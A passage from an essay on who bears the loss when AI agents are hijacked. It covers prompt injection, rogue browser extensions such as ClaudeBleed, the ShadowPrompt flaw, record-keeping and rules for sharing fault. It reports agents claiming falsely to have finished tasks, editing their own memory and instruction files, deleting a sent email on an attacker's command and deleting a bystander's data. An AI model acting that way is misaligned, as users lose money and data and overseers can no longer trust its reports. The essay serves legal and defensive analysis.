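Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own files, who may well pay more attention when they could lose a real database. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he considers prompt injection the bigger worry.

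Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% among users with around 750 sessions, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a page of notes in the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. The same notes report that interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Watching can catch an agent that goes wrong slowly, but not one that deletes a database in nine seconds or sends an email nobody sees.

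Checking requests properly is also expensive. If each check takes ten seconds, a person who sees 50 requests a day spends more than eight minutes on them. If their time is worth $30 an hour, that costs about $4 a day, nearly as much as the users in the worked example would have to spend in a year.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who probably understand the risks better than someone using a browser agent to sort invoices. Ordinary users might approve even more requests without reading them, or they might see so few that they still read each one carefully.

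### When warnings help

Research on browsers suggests that warnings can work if they are rare and specific. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and scam sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings, which often appeared on harmless sites. Browser makers control the design of these warnings, which affects whether people heed them.

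Agents make good warnings harder to write. A browser can warn a user that a particular page is a known scam, but an agent vendor usually knows only that some page might contain hidden instructions. A warning that general is unlikely to help when the user can't see the instructions. A request to approve an $8,000 payment to a new account is more useful, because the user can check the amount and the recipient.

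Users can do more by limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI suggests keeping Atlas logged out of websites where possible, and giving it narrow tasks instead of telling it to read the inbox and do whatever is needed. Keeping it logged out takes one decision, made before any attack, so the user doesn't have to recognise an attack. The user gives up almost nothing if the agent never needed the account.

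### The cheapest precaution on each route

For prompt injection, the AI vendor can probably reduce the risk most cheaply, because one improvement reaches every customer. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows that large improvements are possible, and there is strong evidence that vendors are better than users at spotting an attack. Nobody has published the cost of another round of training or of removing access the agent rarely uses, so it is less clear which is cheaper. But a business that gives its invoice agent access to payroll for no reason can prevent the resulting losses more cheaply than any vendor. It should therefore bear some of those losses, as Shavell's analysis suggests.

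The store and the browser maker seem best placed to stop a malicious extension because they can block or disable it for everyone at once. Chrome's early screening removed half of the malicious extensions it detected within minutes, whereas a user usually sees only a description written by the attacker. AI vendors can also limit what another extension can make their agents do, so the store shouldn't be the only safeguard. How to divide the work between them is uncertain because stores don't publish what careful review costs. A volunteer-run store may also resemble the component maker with $10,000, in which case the threat of a large judgment won't give it the money for better screening.

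The company that wrote the faulty code can usually repair a platform flaw most cheaply, and users can do the least about it. ShadowPrompt strongly supports both points, though it is a single case and the cost of searching for such flaws is unknown. It is harder to choose between Anthropic and Arkose. Arkose's removal of an old page may well have cost less than Anthropic's changing and distributing an extension, but it closed only one way in. Anthropic's narrower rule also protected users from any other faulty page at an address ending in claude.ai, including pages nobody had found yet.

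## Tracing the cause and dividing the loss

Even if Anthropic or Arkose could have prevented a hijack cheaply, a victim who sues must show that the hijack happened and that the company's flaw probably made it possible. If several companies contributed, a court must then decide how much each pays. Both steps depend on records, and the victim usually has few.

### Who has the evidence

Suppose a hijacked agent takes money from a user's account. An investigator would want to answer six questions.

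| Question | Useful record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Text and screenshots sent to the model | AI vendor; the email provider or website may have the original |
| Who sent the instruction? | The message and the page or program it came from | AI vendor, if its software logged the source |
| Which extensions were running? | Names, versions and update times | The browser on the user's computer; the store knows which versions it published |
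| What access did the agent have? | Permissions, open logins and approval settings | Browser and AI vendor; in a business, also its administrators |
| What did the agent do? | Emails, payments and deletions | Email provider, bank or cloud company |
| Was a component faulty? | Versions online and visits to each page | Component maker |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why nobody in the chain has all the relevant information. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers decide how the models are used but are often smaller and less technically capable. A supplier like Arkose may know even less, because it provides a puzzle for a web page and has no reason to expect an agent to follow instructions on that page.

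In the ShadowPrompt case, Arkose's server log would help verify the victim's browser history and Anthropic's records, because it might show a request for the obsolete puzzle page at the same moment. Each record alone could have an innocent explanation, but together they would be strong evidence.

A log must record both the text of each prompt and where it came from. The sender's web address would be enough to trace ShadowPrompt but not ClaudeBleed, where the rogue extension's messages appeared to come from claude.ai. For the version of ClaudeBleed found in July, Chrome's flag showing whether a person or a program had clicked would be a better clue.

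Long tasks are harder to reconstruct. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that does harm after 30 reasoning steps and 12 uses of outside tools. An investigator has to understand the whole sequence to explain the last step, which current methods don't fully allow. According to the survey, attackers can also design attacks so that no single party looks responsible. They can destroy evidence too, as LayerX showed when its rogue extension made Claude delete an email it had just sent.

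An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tested agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. The agents could also edit the files that held their memory and instructions. A record meant for use in court therefore needs a copy stored where the agent can't change it.

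A company may have the decisive record and fail to produce it. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a lawsuit over a 2019 collision in Florida. Tesla said it didn't have the crash data. A hacker working for the victims then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers. A victim of a hijacked agent may have no such chip to examine, because much of the evidence exists only on the vendor's servers. A court can order the vendor to disclose its logs, but this helps only if the logs were kept.

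### What companies reveal

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices. This is partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks, and partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. When an attacker hijacks an agent through a platform flaw, a browser maker, an extension store and a component supplier can also share responsibility.

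The law firm Hogan Lovells expects companies to argue in court that nobody can prove what happened inside a "black box", but doubts that uncertainty alone will excuse ordinary carelessness. The black-box argument is more plausible for prompt injection than for ShadowPrompt, where the flaws were in ordinary code that an expert could read and test.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, found that the developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether anyone could monitor the agent's individual steps. Companies may keep detailed logs that they don't publish, but unless customers can find out what a vendor records, they can't choose one based on whether its records would help in a dispute.

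### Calculating responsibility from records

Hu and colleagues propose building provenance records into agents, meaning records of where each instruction and action came from and which component produced it. For every company or person involved, an investigator would estimate a causal contribution:

contribution = chance of the harm with the party's decisions − chance of the harm without them

A party would be responsible in proportion to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Companies couldn't avoid responsibility by choosing not to investigate a danger, because the standard would be what a well-informed company in their position would have foreseen. Any remaining responsibility would go to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

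The formula gives a reasonable result for the user in the ShadowPrompt case but a less useful one for the two companies. Suppose the attack was certain to work with both flaws and impossible if either was missing. The contributions of Anthropic and Arkose would each be 1 − 0 = 1. The user's visit to the attacker's page would also have a contribution of 1, but the user couldn't have foreseen the harm and so would get no share. If both companies should have foreseen it, their shares would be equal even if one had been much more careless than the other, a difference a jury would want to consider.

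The formula also has no obvious place for an outside attacker, because Hu and colleagues divide responsibility among the parties that developed, deployed or maintained parts of the system.

Hu and colleagues trained monitors to spot failing agents from the early steps of a task. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors did much better than random guessing. In one example, an agent's switch to an outside search engine was a warning sign, with a failure risk of 0.434. The monitor detected a pattern associated with failure, and the researchers themselves attributed the switch to the platform operator for not restricting where the agent could go. The tests measured failed tasks, not deliberate hijacks.

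Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that after an agent causes harm, courts treat its pursuit of a goal as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safety design as evidence of care, then trace each back to the people who shaped it. In a hijack, the apparent intent may come from the attacker. The safety design would be more useful evidence, since it could show that the vendor let the agent take instructions from too many web pages.

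### The cost to privacy

A complete record of an agent's work would include much of its user's private life. To show that one supplier's email contained hidden instructions, a vendor might have to keep every email the agent read, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Thieves would want such an archive, just as they would want a store's history of what its extensions did.

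Vendors can reduce this danger by recording less. A vendor could keep a digital fingerprint of an email instead of its text. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text. If the user still had the email, an expert could recalculate the code and check whether anyone had changed the message. The method wouldn't help if the instructions came from a web page that the attacker had since taken down, because nobody can recover the text from the code.

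Deleting records quickly protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence before victims know they need it. The public learned about ShadowPrompt in late March 2026. By then, a vendor that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the record of an attack in early January. A reasonable compromise would be to keep sources, times and permissions for about a year but delete the content much sooner, unless the user reported a problem.

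Record-keeping also costs money, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it favours large companies. They answer that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does, and that better records would build trust. This may persuade a company selling agents to banks, but it does little to help a volunteer who maintains a free extension. Vendors also have a reason to resist keeping detailed logs, which could be used as evidence to make them pay for harm.

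### Rules for several parties at fault

American states differ on how to divide a loss among the parties who contributed to it. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable amount from any one of the responsible parties. That party can then seek contributions from the others, which lawyers call recourse. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and if one can't pay, the victim bears that party's share of the loss.

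Most states also reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence. More than thirty of these states award nothing if the victim's share is too large, which means 50% or more in some and over 50% in others. Four other states and, for most claims, Washington, D.C. generally refuse compensation to a victim who is even 1% at fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, call these points "cliffs" because one percentage point of fault can decide whether someone receives a large sum or nothing. Joint and several liability can also have a cliff, because in some states it applies only to a defendant with more than half the fault.

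These rules apply to losses that can't be separated by cause. Suppose an attacker steals $60,000 through an account the agent needed and $30,000 through a payroll account the business had connected for no reason. A court could treat the two sums separately and make the business bear a much larger share of the second.

### A $90,000 loss

In an invented example, a user suffers a $90,000 loss that can't be separated in this way. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the AI vendor, 30% to a component maker, 10% to the extension store and 10% to the user. The component maker is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

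The user's own share is $9,000, which leaves $81,000 to recover. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect all of it from the vendor. If each company owes only its own share, the vendor pays $45,000 and the store pays $9,000, so the user gets $54,000. The missing $27,000 is the bankrupt company's share.

Some states divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The vendor, store and user are at fault in the ratio 5:1:1, so the vendor would take on another $19,286, and the store and user another $3,857 each.

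| Rule | Vendor pays the user | Store pays the user | User recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, collected from the vendor | $81,000 | $0 | $81,000 |
| Missing share divided among the rest | $64,286 | $12,857 | $77,143 |
| Own share only | $45,000 | $9,000 | $54,000 |

In the first row, the vendor can still ask the store for a contribution. If it recovers only the store's $9,000 share, it still pays $72,000. If the court also makes the store bear its part of the missing share, the vendor pays $67,500 and the store pays $13,500. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case in which two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault had to split the whole amount 20:80 because a third couldn't pay.

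In a state that imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault, the vendor's 50% is not enough, and the user gets $54,000. If the jury moves one percentage point of fault from the component maker to the vendor, the user can recover $81,000.

Now suppose a much less sympathetic jury puts 55% of the fault on the user, 25% on the vendor, 15% on the component maker and 5% on the store. Without a cut-off, the user could recover $40,500 under joint and several liability, or $27,000 if each company paid only its own share. In a state with a cut-off at half, the user would get nothing.

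The cut-off would apply differently if the money had belonged to an outsider, such as a customer who paid a forged invoice. The court would then consider the customer's fault, and the customer could also sue the user. An outsider who did nothing wrong can't lose a claim because the agent's user was careless.

### When the attacker gets a share

Defendants in a hijacking case will want the jury to assign most of the fault to the attacker, who acted deliberately but whom nobody can find. States disagree about whether juries may do this. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where an unknown gunman shot a man in a store's parking lot, the Florida Supreme Court didn't let the businesses responsible for the lot reduce their liability by assigning fault to the gunman. Many other states let juries compare careless and deliberate conduct.

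Suppose the jury in the original example assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker and divides the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before. The vendor then has 20%, the component maker 12%, the store 4% and the user 4%. If each company pays only its own share, the user recovers $21,600 instead of $54,000. Under joint and several liability, the user recovers $86,400, slightly more than before, because the user's share of the fault has fallen to 4%.

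Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on dividing liability, a company that fails in its duty to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. This rule fits hijacks well. The vendor would owe its own 20% and the attacker's 60%, or $72,000. With another $3,600 from the store, the user would recover $75,600. As under the EU directive, the vendor couldn't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. However, states don't have to follow the *Restatement*.

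Assigning part of the fault to an attacker can also bring a user's share below the cut-off for recovery. If the attacker is assigned 60% of the fault in the case where the user had 55%, the user's share falls to 22%. If the state counts the attacker when it compares fault, the user can recover $10,800 even if each company pays only its own share.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

All of these results depend on percentages that a jury has to choose. In their November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They first had to pass a short test on what counts as legal fault. Each then judged two of four invented cases, always with a loss of $100,000:

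- A man posted fake recordings of an influencer pleading for help. A scammer used one to convince the influencer's husband that someone had kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's advice to see a doctor, followed a friend's suggestion to fast and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
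- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website. To free up space, the agent deleted data belonging to a neighbour's online store, which was on the same server.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI vendor and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money. A third of them saw rules without cliffs, while the rest saw one of four rules with a cliff: joint and several liability, the same rule with a 51% threshold, no recovery for a victim with any fault, or no recovery for a victim whose fault reaches 50%.

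Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The AI system received some fault in 97 of 389 individual answers. In 71 of those 97, when participants could no longer assign fault to the AI system, they moved some of its share to the victim or user rather than all of it to the vendor. One participant who had assigned the AI system 15% then raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the vendor's from 40% to 30%.

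The 73% figure is based on expecting the vendor to take on all the fault assigned to its AI system. If we instead expect that fault to spread in proportion to the other parties' original shares, the victim or user gained more fault than expected in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for two answers that gave the AI system 100%.) The lower figure is safer evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, but some people may simply have changed their minds, since no comparison group reconsidered its answers with the AI system still included.

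Learning about the money had little effect. None of the four rules with a cliff produced a statistically significant change on its own. Together they raised the share of answers on the side favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that saw no such rule. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

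Small effects could have gone undetected. For the 51% threshold, the estimated change was 6.8 points, but the interval (−1.3 to 14.9) included zero. Many answers were also too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. The software showed participants their earlier percentages, which may have encouraged them to repeat those answers.

The participants read short descriptions, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and didn't discuss the cases with one another. Real juries include people without degrees, and jurors can change one another's minds. None of the cases involved a hijacked agent. The kidnapping case included a scammer who wasn't caught, but participants couldn't assign him a share. The vendor was always a single company, with no separate component maker, browser or store.

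The deleted-data case is the closest to an agent accident like the one at PocketOS. Participants gave the online store's owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, an average of 41% of the fault. In one group of 51 answers, 17 put the owner's share between 50% and 70%, which would have left the owner with no compensation under a rule with a cut-off at half. These results are a warning for businesses without backups, but they don't show how jurors would treat a ShadowPrompt victim, who had missed no obvious precaution.

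*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people tended to blame a human more than an AI, even when both did the same thing. But participants also saw the developer as an important cause, and they assigned the user a smaller share of the causal responsibility when the developer was included. When the system was split into an agent program and the language model behind it, they considered the program more of a cause. A company like Cursor might therefore attract more blame than the supplier of its model. However, the study measured ordinary people's judgements of cause, not legal verdicts.

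### A real jury and a Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between the maker and the user of a partly automated product. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection into a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

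In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so these sums together were 33% of total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which don't depend on that share.

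The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in late August.

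The victims argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) answers that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that McGee was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The Chamber argues that making Tesla pay for such recklessness will discourage companies from adding safety features. An AI vendor could make a similar argument about prompt injection, which has no complete defence. The argument would be less convincing for ShadowPrompt, since web developers already knew how to check the exact address of a message.

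The verdict shows that a jury may mostly blame the user and still hold the maker partly responsible. It doesn't show how a jury would treat a hijack, because the Tesla case involved no criminal and McGee's mistake was easy to understand. The victims had also suffered physical harm, which is easier to claim compensation for than stolen money.

The victims were also bystanders, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. With the same split of fault, a driver suing Tesla would get nothing in most states. Users of AI agents could face the same problem. If a jury put 67% of the fault on a business owner, the customer who paid a forged invoice might still have a claim against the vendor, but in most states the owner would not.

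### Should a large company pay for a small one's flaw?

Someone has to bear the $27,000 that the bankrupt component maker leaves unpaid. Supporters of joint and several liability would rather put it on a company that helped cause the loss than on a user with only 10% of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues favour the rule for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally limit defendants to their own shares but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. They also acknowledge that the rule can't help when blame shifts from the AI system to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

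Opponents say the rule can make a company's wealth matter more than its fault. The store in the example is responsible for $9,000 of the loss but could be made to pay $81,000. It may never have dealt with the component maker, and its right to a contribution from that company is worthless if the company is bankrupt. If the vendor were bankrupt as well, the store would bear everyone's share except the user's. A large company might respond by refusing to work with small suppliers, including careful ones.

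The best reply to opponents is that the vendor chose the component maker. The vendor could have checked the component maker's security, required it to carry insurance or built the agent without that component, while the user probably didn't know the component maker existed. If vendors pay only their own shares, they can even benefit when a component maker has no money. In the example, every percentage point of fault that the vendor's lawyers shift to the bankrupt component maker saves the vendor $900 and costs the user the same amount.

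Opponents can answer that this reasoning applies to the vendor but not to the store, which chose neither the component nor its maker. That is a good reason to treat the two companies differently. A legislature could make the vendor liable for flaws in the components it builds into its agent and limit the store to its own share. In the example, the vendor would owe $45,000 for its own fault and $27,000 for the component maker's, and the store would owe $9,000. The user would still recover the full $81,000.
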